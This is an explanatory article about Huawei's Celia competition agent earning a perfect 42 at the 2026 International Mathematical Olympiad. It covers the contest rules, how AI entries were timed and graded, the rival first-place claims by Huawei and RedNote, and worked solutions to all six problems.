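# Huawei's Celia and its perfect score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad

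## Celia, the Olympiad and the July 2026 announcement

In July 2026 an AI system from Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, chips and telecoms equipment, scored 42 out of 42 on the six problems of the 67th International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Shanghai. Huawei entered the system under the name of its consumer assistant, Celia (Xiaoyi in Chinese), and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. No AI had earned full marks at the contest before, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu, a Chinese company known in English as RedNote, announced the same score for its own model in the same week, and press reports soon disagreed about which company had achieved it first.

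### The contest

The IMO is a yearly mathematics competition for pre-university students under 20. It began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries. Each country now sends a team of up to six contestants, who work individually. They sit two papers of three problems each on consecutive days, which in 2026 were 15 and 16 July. They have four and a half hours for each paper (CMS, *All Members of Math Team Canada Win Medals*, 2026).

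Contestants hand in a proof, which is an argument that starts from the problem's assumptions and reaches the conclusion by steps a reader can check. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, contrasted this with exams in which only the final answer counts. Suppose a problem asks which whole numbers have some property, and the answer is "exactly the multiples of 3". Trying the first thirty numbers by hand, or the first million by computer, will probably be enough to guess this, but it provides very little of the proof, which has to show that every multiple of 3 has the property and that no other number does.

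Each problem carries 7 points, so a perfect score of 42 requires complete proofs of all six. Graders give some partial credit, but not much, judging by one team's results. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists 36 marks for the six British contestants, and 34 are a 7, a 1 or a 0. One contestant solved four problems completely, got one point on a fifth and finished with 29, just enough for gold. Another solved three and got five points from the rest, for 26 and a silver medal.

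The 2026 contest had 666 contestants from 117 countries, both record numbers, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Seven contestants scored 42, including two Americans, one Briton and, according to 香港中通社's *中國隊獲第67屆國際數學奧林匹克賽團體第一* (2026), three members of the Chinese team.

A gold medal required 29 points, silver 23 and bronze 16. The Jury, the body of team leaders that governs the contest, sets new cutoffs each year. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) describes the rules. Gold, silver and bronze medals should be in a ratio of roughly 1 : 2 : 3, and no more than half the contestants should get a medal unless two thirds of the Jury agree. Since 2015 the leaders have voted on charts of how many medals each option would produce, without seeing the scores behind them, which makes it harder for them to favour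 their own students. In 2026 the Jury awarded 55 gold, 105 silver and 189 bronze medals. The total of 349 was 16 more than half the field, so the Jury must have used the exception. Another 141 contestants received honourable mentions, the award below bronze.

The phrase "gold-medal level", which AI companies like to use, therefore means something different from year to year. A score of 42 always means full marks on all six problems, although their difficulty varies.

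### The assistant and the competition agent

Celia is Huawei's counterpart to Apple's Siri. Huawei launched the assistant in China in 2018 as Xiaoyi and released a version for other markets as Celia in April 2020. By then, the trade conflict between China and the United States had left Huawei's new phones without Google's services, including Google Assistant, and the company needed a replacement. Celia could place calls, set alarms and translate signs through the camera.

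Both names are still in use, Xiaoyi in Chinese texts and Celia in most others, so a reader who searches for only one will miss much of the coverage. 千龙网's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026), published on 30 July, uses both. It reports that Xiaoyi scored 28.6 points out of 30 on the theory paper of a later contest, the International Physics Olympiad. It also quotes the physics organisers in both languages, with the name given as Xiaoyi in the Chinese and Celia in the English.

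The product has grown considerably since 2020. ITBear's *华为小艺斩获IMO2026满分金牌 彰显AI在复杂数学求解领域新突破* (2026) places it at the centre of the AI functions in HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. Celia interprets a user's request, searches a library of small services ("Skills") from outside developers, and runs a suitable one on the appropriate device, which may be a phone, tablet, car, home screen or watch. Huawei also uses the name for a tool that developers use to build HarmonyOS agents, which iF Design's *Celia Agent Platform* (2026) describes.

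The system that took on the Olympiad problems was a specialised program that shares a brand with the Celia assistant. Huawei's announcement calls it a "competition Agent". *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026), published on the technology site IT168, adds that Huawei had tuned it for contests and that it was not a general-purpose model. The perfect score therefore does not show how well Celia would help a phone owner with homework. Some of the technology may eventually reach the assistant. After the physics contest, Huawei said in the article carried by 千龙网 that the architecture behind its physics result would come to the Celia app in stages, in later versions.

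### Models, agents and two kinds of proof

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that training has adjusted until the network is good at continuing text. It reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Writing a two-page proof takes a thousand or more of these rounds.

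Developers can train such a model further to reason at length before it commits to an answer, usually through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. But longer arguments leave more room for error. If each step had a 99% chance of being correct, and the errors were independent, a hundred-step argument would be entirely correct only about 37% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and a good model may do much better than 99%, but the calculation shows why a single attempt at a hard problem is unreliable.

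One response is to build an agent, which is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, often with tools such as a calculator or a code interpreter, to carry out a multi-step task. For a mathematics problem, the program could request ten draft proofs, send each one back to the model to check for mistakes, and have the model fix any it finds. The model may be one that anybody can download. The agent adds the instructions, the order of the calls and the rule for when to stop. Huawei's announcement did not name the language model its agent uses, although the company has a recent one of its own, openPangu 2.0 Pro.

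The proofs come in two kinds. A natural-language proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, like the proofs students write. For example, to show that the sum of two even numbers is even, it is enough to write, "Call the numbers 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is even." A person or another model has to read the proof and judge it, filling in what the text leaves out, such as the fact that a and b are whole numbers.

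A formal proof is written in a programming language such as Lean, with the theorem and all its assumptions in exact notation, and a computer checks every line against fixed logical rules. If the check succeeds, a human only has to verify that the formal theorem matches the original problem. Translating a proof into this form is laborious, since a step that a mathematician covers in half a sentence may take many lines of code. Natural-language proofs are easier to read, but long ones can be hard to verify, as Myers, a former IMO gold medallist, said of the AI entries of 2025 in remarks reported by 刘 (2025) in *AI模型取得国际奥数竞赛金牌级成绩*.

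### Earlier AI scores

Two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, solved four of the six problems in 2024, for 28 points. They took two to three days, wrote their solutions in Lean and missed the gold cutoff by one point. In July 2025, OpenAI announced a score of 35 points with a system that worked in natural language, and Google DeepMind announced the same result two days later, also with a natural-language system. According to the IMO's *Results* table, 35 was the gold cutoff that year. Each system failed to solve one problem, and five students beat them with full marks, as Dawn (2025) noted.

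| Year | Contestants | Gold medals | Gold cutoff | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 609 | 58 | 29 | 28 |
| 2025 | 630 | 72 | 35 | 35 |
| 2026 | 666 | 55 | 29 | 42 |

### Who was first

The 2026 Olympiad closed on Monday 20 July. In its closing notice, the IMO (2026) congratulated the contestants and thanked the staff and volunteers but did not mention AI, and news of the AI results came from the companies instead.

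Among the dated reports, Huawei's announcement came out first. At 22:33 on Tuesday 21 July, the Chinese portal China.com published an unsigned text, 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026). According to the text, the IMO had specially invited Huawei's competition agent, which won gold with full marks. The text also quotes Dolinar's congratulations. Its headline claims that this is the first time anywhere that an agent has solved the IMO problems with full marks.

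Huawei's device cloud service posted the result on its own account on Wednesday 22 July. ITBear reported the post the next morning, including the score, the gold medal and the areas of mathematics involved, but no claim to be first. Huawei's "gold" describes the level of the score, since an AI system is not a contestant and the 55 gold medals of 2026 went to students.

Reports differed on which company was first. Early on Wednesday afternoon 钟 wrote that other companies had made progress on the same problems but that Huawei had reached full marks before them. At 20:30 that evening, some 22 hours after the China.com text, the *South China Morning Post* published Chen's article, which credits RedNote's model, dots-note-3.0, with being first and does not mention Huawei. AFP's report of 23 July named both companies and called them the first AI labs to announce their scores.

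In a statement that AFP quoted, RedNote claimed that "no large language model had ever achieved a perfect score" under the IMO's official judging. Official judging matters because once the problems are public, anyone can run a model on them and mark the result privately. However, Huawei could also meet this condition, since the IMO's president had confirmed its score too.

The remaining distinction, between "agent" and "large language model", does not separate the two results very well. An agent of this kind contains a language model, so a perfect score for Huawei's agent would normally be a perfect score for some language model too. A developer can also run a language model inside a program that calls it many times and describe the result as the model's. Each company seems to have picked the category in which its claim was safe. If the claims are about earlier years, both are true, because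 no agent or language model had scored 42 at an Olympiad before July 2026.

Huawei's and RedNote's competing claims to the lead have little support. Both systems earned full marks on the same six Olympiad problems, and neither company's announcement gives the hour at which graders finished with its proofs. 钟 offers no such time in support of Huawei's lead, nor does Chen for RedNote's. Dated reports place Huawei's announcement most of a day before RedNote's, but that is only the order in which the companies publicized their results.

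## How AI entries were timed, submitted and marked

AI companies at the 2026 Olympiad had four and a half hours for each set of three problems, the same as the students, according to the American chip designer NVIDIA, whose system scored 30 points. NVIDIA is the only entrant that has described its run in detail. Its paper, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), covers the deadline, the problem files, the submissions and the marking. Huawei's announcement gives almost none of these details for Celia, so most of what follows relies on NVIDIA's account, press reports and a statement by RedNote.

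### Who could enter

The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) restrict the contest to student teams from invited countries. Neither the general rules nor the annual rules for Shanghai, last updated in December 2025, have a clause on AI entrants. The closest provision lets deputy team leaders sit the exam, under conditions the host sets, without counting as participants.

The companies must therefore have entered under a separate arrangement. Huawei says it entered by special invitation from the IMO. RedNote said its model was entering for the first time, and NVIDIA describes its participation as official. It is unclear whether the IMO approached every company or some asked to take part. The IMO's *News* (2026) page has no notice about AI entries, although a 4 July item covers OpenAI's offer of ChatGPT Pro subscriptions to gold medallists.

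Readers have to piece together the IMO's conditions for AI entries after the event, but another student contest that summer, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, published rules for its separate AI track before the contest began. The rules set a six-hour window on each of two days, with three problems per window (IOAI, 2026). Entrants were to receive the tasks at the start of the matching student round, and a fixed computing environment would score every entry in the same way.

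### The time limit

Students in Shanghai sat each paper from 8:30 am to 1:00 pm. The companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, AFP reported, and had to submit "within a specified time limit". AFP's report does not give the limit.

Moshkov and colleagues report that NVIDIA's system worked in two sessions of 4.5 hours, on Problems 1 to 3 in the first and Problems 4 to 6 in the second, and searched for proofs of all three problems in each session at the same time. Huawei very likely had the same limit. AFP describes the deadline as applying to the tech firms in general, and Huawei's announcement in 中华网 mentions two consecutive days of competition, which fits NVIDIA's two sessions. However, only NVIDIA has stated the limit in hours, and Huawei has not said how much of the time Celia used.

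NVIDIA's engineers left their system running after the deadline, and after 8 hours and 25 minutes of total search it found a better solution to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians, who did not have the official marking scheme, gave the new solution 4 points. The official graders had given the submitted one 1 point. The extra 3 points would have raised NVIDIA's official score from 30 to 33, but the late solution did not count.

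It is less clear when the sessions took place. Moshkov and colleagues refer to "day 1" and "day 2" but give no clock times. If the first session was on 15 July, the organisers must have given companies three problems before the students sat their second paper. However, the regulations require the Jury and others who know the problems to keep all six confidential until the contest is over. The IMO may have made an exception, or the AI sessions may have started later.

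The delay also meant that an AI system with internet access might have been able to find solutions online, which the students could not do. By the time the companies began, hundreds of people had seen the problems and could have posted solutions. NVIDIA's system had no internet access, so it could not have looked them up. But Moshkov and colleagues present the lack of access as a feature of their design and do not mention an IMO rule that required it.

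A student works alone for 4.5 hours, whereas a company can use the same time to run hundreds of attempts in parallel and submit the best. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compared this to students working separately and handing in only the group's strongest solution. Human scores would probably rise too if the IMO allowed that. The time limit therefore makes the AI results comparable with one another in elapsed time, but it doesn't limit computing power.

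### Human help, tools and the form of a submission

RedNote said in a statement quoted by AFP that "any form of human intervention was strictly prohibited" during testing. This seems to be a rule for every entrant, since it would be strange for the IMO to impose it on RedNote alone, but neither Huawei's announcement nor NVIDIA's paper mentions such a rule.

Tool use seems to have varied among the AI entries. Students may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but the regulations exclude calculators and computers. RedNote's AI lab, Dots studio, says its system used tools to evaluate and improve its proofs (van Weelie, 2026, *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*). NVIDIA used no tools. Since RedNote's entry received an official score, there was probably no general ban on tools for AI systems.

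The organisers gave NVIDIA the problems in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians usually use for papers. NVIDIA's system returned one natural-language proof for each problem. RedNote's system also worked in natural language from reading the problem to writing the proof, according to *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金 创新解法惊艳全场* (2026). Huawei has not said what form its submissions took. They were probably natural-language proofs, because that is what IMO graders read from students, but a system can also search in a formal language and translate the result at the end.

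The published accounts document the following conditions for each company:

| Condition | Huawei | RedNote | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems released after the students' exam | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit | Yes, length not given | Yes, length not given | 4.5 hours per three problems |
| Ban on human intervention | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Proofs in natural language | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
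| Tools | "Tool coordination" among the strengths Huawei lists | Used | Not used |
| Official IMO score | 42 | 42 | 30 |

The first row and the existence of a time limit rest on AFP's general description of the tech firms.

### How graders reach a mark out of 7

The IMO calls its marking process coordination. Before the contest, the Jury approves a marking scheme for each problem, prepared by the Chief Coordinator's team. After the exam, the leader and deputy leader of a student's team assess the student's solution against the scheme. Graders from the host organisation, called coordinators, do the same independently. Two coordinators then meet the team's representatives to try to agree on a whole-number score from 0 to 7.

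If they cannot agree, they take the case to the Problem Captain, who is responsible for that problem, and then to the Chief Coordinator. If that fails, the Jury decides the score. As a further safeguard, the host country's solutions to each problem are coordinated by the leaders of the country that proposed it. The British Mathematical Olympiad lists Luxembourg as the source of Problem 1 and Ukraine as the source of Problem 2, so Luxembourg's leaders would have coordinated the Chinese team's solutions to Problem 1, and Ukraine's leaders would have coordinated its solutions to Problem 2.

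An AI entry does not fit easily into this procedure because it has no team leader to point out that an odd-looking step is valid or to argue for an extra point. The companies have not said whether anybody took that role for them, and Huawei has not said whether its proofs received any special handling because it is a company from the host country. The lack of a leader matters little for a perfect score, since a leader's arguments could only have raised the marks.

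A solution that looks almost finished may get only 1 point out of 7, because graders award points for what it has established, and the hard step usually earns most of the points. Suppose a problem asks for the largest number of counters that fit on a board under some rule, and the answer is 20. A full solution needs an arrangement of 20 counters and a proof that 21 can never fit. The arrangement might be easy to find, and a marking scheme might give 1 point for it. The proof could take two pages. If it depends on a false claim near the top, everything after that claim may be worthless, however careful it is, and the solution earns only the point for the arrangement.

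A proof with an easily repaired gap loses far fewer points. In NVIDIA's tests on other olympiad problems, a jury of three language models marked 25 proofs from 0 to 7, all of which NVIDIA's own checking system had already accepted. The jury gave 23 of them full marks. One proof lost a single point over a minor formality with quantifiers, the "for every" and "there exists" of a mathematical statement. The other got 0 because it relied on a symmetry that did not hold, and a counterexample showed that its answer was wrong. Because language models gave these marks, they illustrate the scale but don't show exactly how an IMO grader would have marked the proofs.

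Many students got single points too. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) shows that on Problem 6, four of the six British students got 1, and that three members of the team led by Raphael Angst got 1 while the other three got 0.

The official graders gave NVIDIA's system 1 point on Problem 3 and 1 on Problem 6, although its internal checks had rated the proofs more highly and put its total at about 32. The separate model jury also overrated both proofs. This is a good reason to give Huawei's official score of 42 more weight than a score a company awards itself.

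### What the IMO confirmed

The IMO's confirmation of Huawei's result has reached the public through Huawei's announcement, which quotes Dolinar as saying, "The solutions from HUAWEI have achieved a perfect score of 42 points". The graders accepted all six solutions as complete and correct, which is the part of Huawei's claim that the IMO was best placed to judge. In the quoted sentence, Dolinar does not mention how the system produced the proofs, how long it took, how much computing power it used or whether a person helped. The words "gold medal" and "first" appear in the surrounding text but not in the quotation.

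In 2025, Dolinar said in remarks quoted by Scientific American that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including the computing power and any human involvement, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) included the same warning and the IMO's statement that the companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models" on the problems. Huawei's 2026 announcement contains no such caveat, but neither it nor the IMO's news page gives an assurance on any of these points, so there is no basis for reading more into the 2026 confirmation than into the earlier ones.

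The marking seems to have become more orderly since 2025, when even the word "official" was in dispute. Luong and Lockhart (2025) wrote in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO coordinators had graded Google DeepMind's solutions by the same criteria as the students', and quoted Dolinar's confirmation of the score. OpenAI had instead asked three former IMO medallists to mark its proofs. In *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, a coordinator at that Olympiad recalled company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to assess solutions on the spot. The coordinator objected that this was nothing like real coordination, which uses confidential marking schemes and discussions among graders to keep the marks consistent, and added that no formal rules governed AI participation.

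*IMO 2025* (2025), a post by another grader, went further and called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", on the grounds that asking a few coordinators for their opinion differs from marking through channels that the whole organisation endorses. The post asked for a controlled test under public conditions set by someone outside the companies.

The 2026 arrangements met part of that request. There was a deadline, at least one entrant received its problem files from the organisers, and official graders marked the submissions. But the conditions were still not public, and no account describes whether the graders took the AI proofs through every stage of coordination or used a shorter procedure.

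The ban on human intervention is the hardest condition for outsiders to check. If Huawei ran Celia on its own computers, as seems likely, the graders in Shanghai would have seen only the finished proofs. The time limit makes secret help harder but does not rule it out, since seven students solved all six problems in the same number of hours. There is no evidence that anyone at Huawei helped. Celia may well not have needed help, given that RedNote's system earned the same official score and an investor quoted by AFP reported full marks for four other models in private tests.

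## The six problems and what full marks required

To score 42, Celia had to prove everything required by six problems in number theory, geometry, combinatorics and algebra. *IMO 2026 Problems* (International Mathematical Olympiad, 2026) gives the official wording. Evan Chen, who had been a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, published full solutions in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) the day after the second paper, drawing partly on the organisers' solutions.

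The International Mathematical Olympiad (2026) also publishes marks by problem for each national team. The table counts the scores of 42 students on seven teams: China, the United States and Britain, which came first, second and joint eighth, and four teams that came 28th, 38th and joint 57th out of 117. All seven finished in the top half, so the field as a whole did worse. The last column gives medians for all contestants from Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a company blog post. The post gives no source for them, but its median total of 16 matches the official rankings, where everyone from 314th to 349th place out of 666 scored 16.

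| Problem | Task | Scored 7 | Scored 1 to 6 | Scored 0 | Average | Median, whole field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number theory: show that a process on a blackboard always ends with the same number | 38 | 4 | 0 | 6.7 | 7 |
| 2 | Geometry: show that two distances are equal | 15 | 14 | 13 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 3 | Combinatorics: find the best guaranteed share in a stick-cutting game | 8 | 12 | 22 | 2.0 | 0 |
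| 4 | Combinatorics and geometry: find the angles for which a player can win a triangle-cutting game | 33 | 8 | 1 | 6.1 | 7 |
| 5 | Algebra: find every function that satisfies two inequalities | 20 | 21 | 1 | 4.9 | 2 |
| 6 | Number theory: show that a sequence eventually repeats its pattern of steps | 10 | 15 | 17 | 2.1 | 0 |

Twelve of the 42 students got full marks on Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5. Six of them also solved the two hardest problems, 3 and 6, and finished with 42 points. Three solved one of the two, and the other three solved neither and finished with 29 points, exactly the gold cutoff.

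### Problem 1: the last number on the board

A blackboard has 2026 integers on it, all greater than 1 and not necessarily different. In each move, Confucius picks two numbers m and n, both greater than 1, from different places on the board and replaces them with gcd(m, n) and lcm(m, n)/gcd(m, n). The gcd is the largest whole number that divides both m and n, and the lcm is the smallest positive number that both divide. He continues as long as he can. The problem is to prove (a) that after finitely many moves exactly one number on the board, M, is greater than 1, and (b) that M does not depend on the moves he chose.

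If the starting numbers are 12 and 18, their gcd is 6 and their lcm is 36. Since 36/6 = 6, the first move replaces them with 6 and 6. The gcd and lcm of 6 and 6 are both 6, so the second move gives 6 and 1. No further move is possible, and M = 6.

For part (a), it is enough to find a whole number that falls with every move and cannot go below zero. Let T be the number of prime factors on the whole board, counted with repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 contributes three. Let N be the number of entries greater than 1. There are two cases:

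- If m and n have a gcd g greater than 1, the two new numbers multiply to lcm(m, n), which is mn/g. The board loses the prime factors of g, so T falls by at least 1. N cannot rise, because both of the old numbers already counted towards it.
- If the gcd is 1, the new numbers are 1 and mn. T stays the same and N falls by 1.

So T + N falls by at least 1 each time, and the moves must run out. In the example, the sum goes from 8 to 6 to 3. When no move is left, at most one number is greater than 1. There must be at least one, because the two numbers a move produces multiply to lcm(m, n), which is greater than 1. The proof needs this short check to exclude a board full of 1s.

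The solution to part (b) treats each prime separately. Let a and b be the exponents of a prime p in m and n. For example, the prime 2 has exponent 2 in 12 = 2² × 3 and exponent 1 in 18 = 2 × 3². The gcd contains p to the smaller exponent, min(a, b), and the lcm contains it to the larger. Dividing the lcm by the gcd subtracts the smaller exponent from the larger, which leaves |a − b|. Each move therefore replaces a and b with min(a, b) and |a − b|.

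Any whole number that divides both a and b also divides the two new exponents. The reverse holds too, because the larger old exponent is the sum of the new ones. So the gcd of all 2026 exponents of p never changes. At the end, M has some exponent e and the other 2025 numbers, all equal to 1, have exponent 0, so the gcd is e. Therefore e equals the gcd of the starting exponents. The same holds for every prime, so the starting numbers determine M.

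A board with 4, 6 and 9 can reach 1, 1, 6 in three moves or five, depending on Confucius's choices. If he starts with 4 and 9, he can go to 1, 6, 36, then 1, 6, 6, then 1, 1, 6. If he starts with 4 and 6, he can go to 2, 6, 9, then 1, 6, 18, then 1, 3, 6, then 1, 2, 3, then 1, 1, 6. Evan Chen describes the process as essentially a Euclidean algorithm, the method of finding a gcd by repeated subtraction, run on 2026 numbers.

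### Problems 2, 4 and 5

In Problem 2, from Ukraine, M and N are the midpoints of sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC. Points K and L lie inside the triangle, with ∠KBA = ∠ACL, ∠LBK = ∠LNC and ∠LCK = ∠BMK. O is the centre of the circle through A, K and L. Contestants had to prove that OM = ON.

The solution in Evan Chen's notes, credited to Andrew Gu and Kevin Sun, extends BK to meet AC at X and CL to meet AB at Y. Each of the three angle conditions then means that four particular points lie on one circle. The rest of the proof repeatedly uses the power of a point. If a line through a point P crosses a circle at Q and R, the product PQ × PR is the same for every such line and depends only on the circle's radius and the distance from P to its centre.

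Let E and F be the midpoints of BY and CX. The longest step is to show that the circle through A, K and L also passes through E and F. The power of M is then MA × ME, and the power of N is NA × NF. The first angle condition gives AM × AY = AN × AX. Since ME is half of AY and NF is half of AX, the two powers are equal, so M and N are the same distance from O.

That argument fits on little more than a page, whereas *MechGeo* (2026) reports a 569-line formal proof of the same problem, which the language model GPT-5.6-Sol wrote in Lean in about 82 minutes. The Lean statement differs slightly from the exam's. It allows K and L to lie on the edges of certain triangles, while the official text requires them to be strictly inside. This difference is harmless because the proof still covers all the original cases, along with some others. If the Lean statement had instead assumed more than the exam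 did, the result would have been a valid proof of an easier problem. In *Magenta*, Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a separate model to their own system to catch such changes.

Problem 2 was harder for students than its place on the paper suggests. Thirteen of the 42 scored 0 on it, including Chen Yang of the Chinese team, who got full marks on Problem 6. Andrej Ševera, whose team came 38th, scored 0 on Problem 2 and 7 on Problem 3.

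Problem 4, from Switzerland, is a game about an angle θ that both players know. Shan-Yu makes a paper triangle. Mulan wins as soon as the triangle has an angle of θ. Until then, she cuts it from one corner to a point on the opposite side, and Shan-Yu throws away one of the two pieces. The answer is that Mulan can force a win exactly when θ = 180°/n for a whole number n of at least 2, which includes 90°, 60°, 45° and 36° but not 50° or 120°.

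Mulan can win once the triangle has an angle that is a multiple of θ. If the angle is 3θ, for example, she cuts it into θ and 2θ. Shan-Yu has to leave her one of them, and if he leaves 2θ she halves it. To get such a multiple, she first cuts along an altitude, which gives her a right-angled triangle whichever piece survives. If θ is 90°, she has already won. Otherwise she makes a cut that meets the longest side at an angle of kθ, where kθ lies between 45° and 90°. The angle on the other side of the cut is 180° − kθ, which is also a multiple of θ because 180° is, so either piece gives her the angle she needs.

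Full marks also required a proof that Mulan cannot win for any other θ. Shan-Yu starts with a triangle in which no angle is a multiple of θ. If Mulan's cut creates a multiple of θ in one piece, each new angle in the other piece is the sum or difference of a multiple and a non-multiple, so it cannot be a multiple. Shan-Yu keeps that other piece and can repeat this forever.

Problem 5, from Latvia, asks for every function f that takes positive numbers to positive numbers and satisfies, for all positive x and y,

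√((x² + f(y)²)/2) ≥ (f(x) + y)/2 ≥ √(x · f(y)).

The solutions are f(x) = x + c for any constant c ≥ 0. (Evan Chen's notes give the condition as c > 0, but c = 0 also works, and the proof there treats that function separately.) They are easy to check, because the middle expression becomes the ordinary average of x and f(y), while the left side is their quadratic mean and the right side is their geometric mean. The quadratic mean is always at least the ordinary average, which is always at least the geometric mean.

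Showing that nothing else works is harder. A good start is to replace x with f(t) and y with t. Both outer expressions become f(t), so the middle one must too. Then t, f(t) and f(f(t)) are equally spaced, and applying f again continues the sequence with the same step. The step could still depend on t, so a proof has to exclude two different positive steps, and then a function that moves some numbers by D and leaves others where they are. For the second case, the notes show that if f moves a number by D, it moves every number within distance D of it by the same amount. The shift then spreads to all positive numbers.

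Half of the students in the table got a partial score on Problem 5, more than on any other problem. A student can get stuck at several points partway through the solution, and a proof that omits the mixed case can look complete.

The four problems seem to have had the same order of difficulty for one AI system as for the students. Moshkov and colleagues report that NVIDIA's system generated about 6 million tokens before reaching the proof it submitted for Problem 1, 20 million for Problem 4, 36 million for Problem 5 and 227 million for Problem 2.

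### Problem 3: sharing a stick

Liu Bang and Xiang Yu want to divide a stick of length 1. Liu marks at most n points on it, and then Xiang marks at most n others. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns claiming pieces, with Liu going first. The problem, from Russia, is to find, for each n, the largest total length Liu can guarantee.

Suppose each may make one mark. If Liu marks the middle, Xiang adds no mark and they get half each. Liu does better by marking the stick one third of the way along, which gives segments of 1/3 and 2/3. If Xiang then halves the longer segment, there are three equal pieces and Liu gets two. No other mark helps Xiang more, so Liu is guaranteed 2/3 of the stick. With n marks each, Liu should make segments in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ, which guarantees 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) of the stick. That is 4/7 with two marks each and 8/15 with three.

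A contestant might guess this answer after working out a few small cases. The proof must show that Xiang can always stop Liu from getting more than this amount, and that Liu can always get at least this much. Both parts use the fact that each player should take the longest piece left, so the players take one piece each from every pair of equal pieces.

For the first half, Liu has cut the stick into n + 1 segments. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ ways to choose a group of them, including the empty group, and each group's total length is between 0 and 1. Two of these totals must therefore differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). Xiang takes two such groups, ignores any segments they share, and imagines them laid side by side. He copies the breaks in each group onto the other, so that the pieces form matching pairs with a small leftover, and he halves every remaining segment. Liu's lead is then at most the length of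 the leftover, which gives the bound.

Many proofs seem to have failed here. Evan Chen describes a common failed approach in which Xiang repeatedly takes the two longest pieces and either halves the longest or cuts from it a copy of the second longest. Each step removes a matching pair, and the method works in small cases. It fails for a stick of length 31 with segments of 12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09, where Xiang needs to keep Liu's lead to 1 or less. If he always cuts off a copy of the second-longest piece, he is left with 12.80 − 6.42 = 6.38, then 6.38 − 5.35 = 1.03, then 4.34 − 2.09 = 2.25, and finally 2.25 − 1.03 = 1.22. Every other sequence of choices also ends above 1.

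Comparing groups of segments works immediately. The segments 4.34 and 2.09 add up to 6.43, which is 0.01 more than the 6.42 segment. Xiang cuts the 6.42 into 4.34 and 2.08, trims the 2.09 to 2.08, and halves the other two segments, which leaves Liu ahead by 0.01. The step-by-step method does not find this division because it compares only two pieces at a time.

The second half has a short proof that is not easy to find. If the stick is scaled so that Liu's segments are 1, 2, 4, ..., 2ⁿ, then after k turns Xiang has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ⁻² + ... + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If this bound first failed on turn k, the piece Xiang had just taken would be longer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. All 2k pieces taken so far would be at least as long, so they would have come from Liu's k longest segments. Xiang would hold at most half the combined length of those segments, because Liu took a piece at least as long before each of Xiang's turns.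 But that half equals the bound, so the bound cannot have failed. After n turns Xiang has at most 2ⁿ − 1, which leaves at least 2ⁿ for Liu.

Of the 12 partial scores on Problem 3 in the table, six were 1s, one was a 3 and five were 4s. Three of the 4s went to Americans, according to the IMO. A 4 may have been the mark for proving one half completely, but the marking scheme is not public. At least nine students solved the problem, including the one perfect scorer who was on none of the seven teams. Many AI systems also failed to solve it. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) counted 18 runs by weaker models, none of which solved it, and NVIDIA's entry got one point.

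### Problem 6: a sequence with a hidden period

Problem 6, from Taiwan, defines a sequence that starts with any whole number greater than 1. Each later term is the smallest whole number that is larger than the previous term and shares a factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. Contestants had to prove that the steps between terms repeat, meaning that there are positive whole numbers T and L such that moving T places along the sequence always adds L.

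Evan Chen gives the example a₁ = 15. The sequence runs 15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45, 48, 50, 54 and so on. From the ninth term onwards, each term is 30 more than the term eight places before it, so T = 8 and L = 30. The sequence consists of exactly the numbers from 15 onwards divisible by 6, 10 or 15.

A computer can generate thousands of terms and make the pattern obvious, but why a pattern must exist is harder to see. Each new term adds a condition that all later terms must meet, and it can introduce new primes. If infinitely many primes continued to affect later terms, the sequence might never settle into a pattern.

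The key is that large primes are irrelevant. In the example, 42 = 2 × 3 × 7 is the first term divisible by 7. But 18 = 2 × 3² came earlier, and any number that shares a factor with 18 is divisible by 2 or 3, so it also shares a factor with 42. This means 42 adds no new condition. The proof shows that the same is true of every term divisible by a prime larger than a₁².

Suppose such a term is p × c, where p is the large prime. The term shares a prime factor q with a₁. Since q is at most a₁, it is smaller than p and must divide c. In the list c, qc, q²c and so on, each number is q times the one before. Since p × c is more than q times a₁, some number in the list lies between a₁ and p × c. That number has the same prime factors as c. By induction, no earlier term that adds a condition of its own has a large prime factor, so any prime factor it shares with p × c also divides c. The number from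 the list therefore meets all the conditions and belongs to the sequence. It comes before p × c and has no prime factor that p × c lacks, so the condition from p × c is redundant.

Once this is done, only finitely many primes matter. Whether a number belongs to the sequence depends on which of those primes divide it, and this depends only on its remainder after division by their product. That product can serve as L, and T is the number of remainders that occur.

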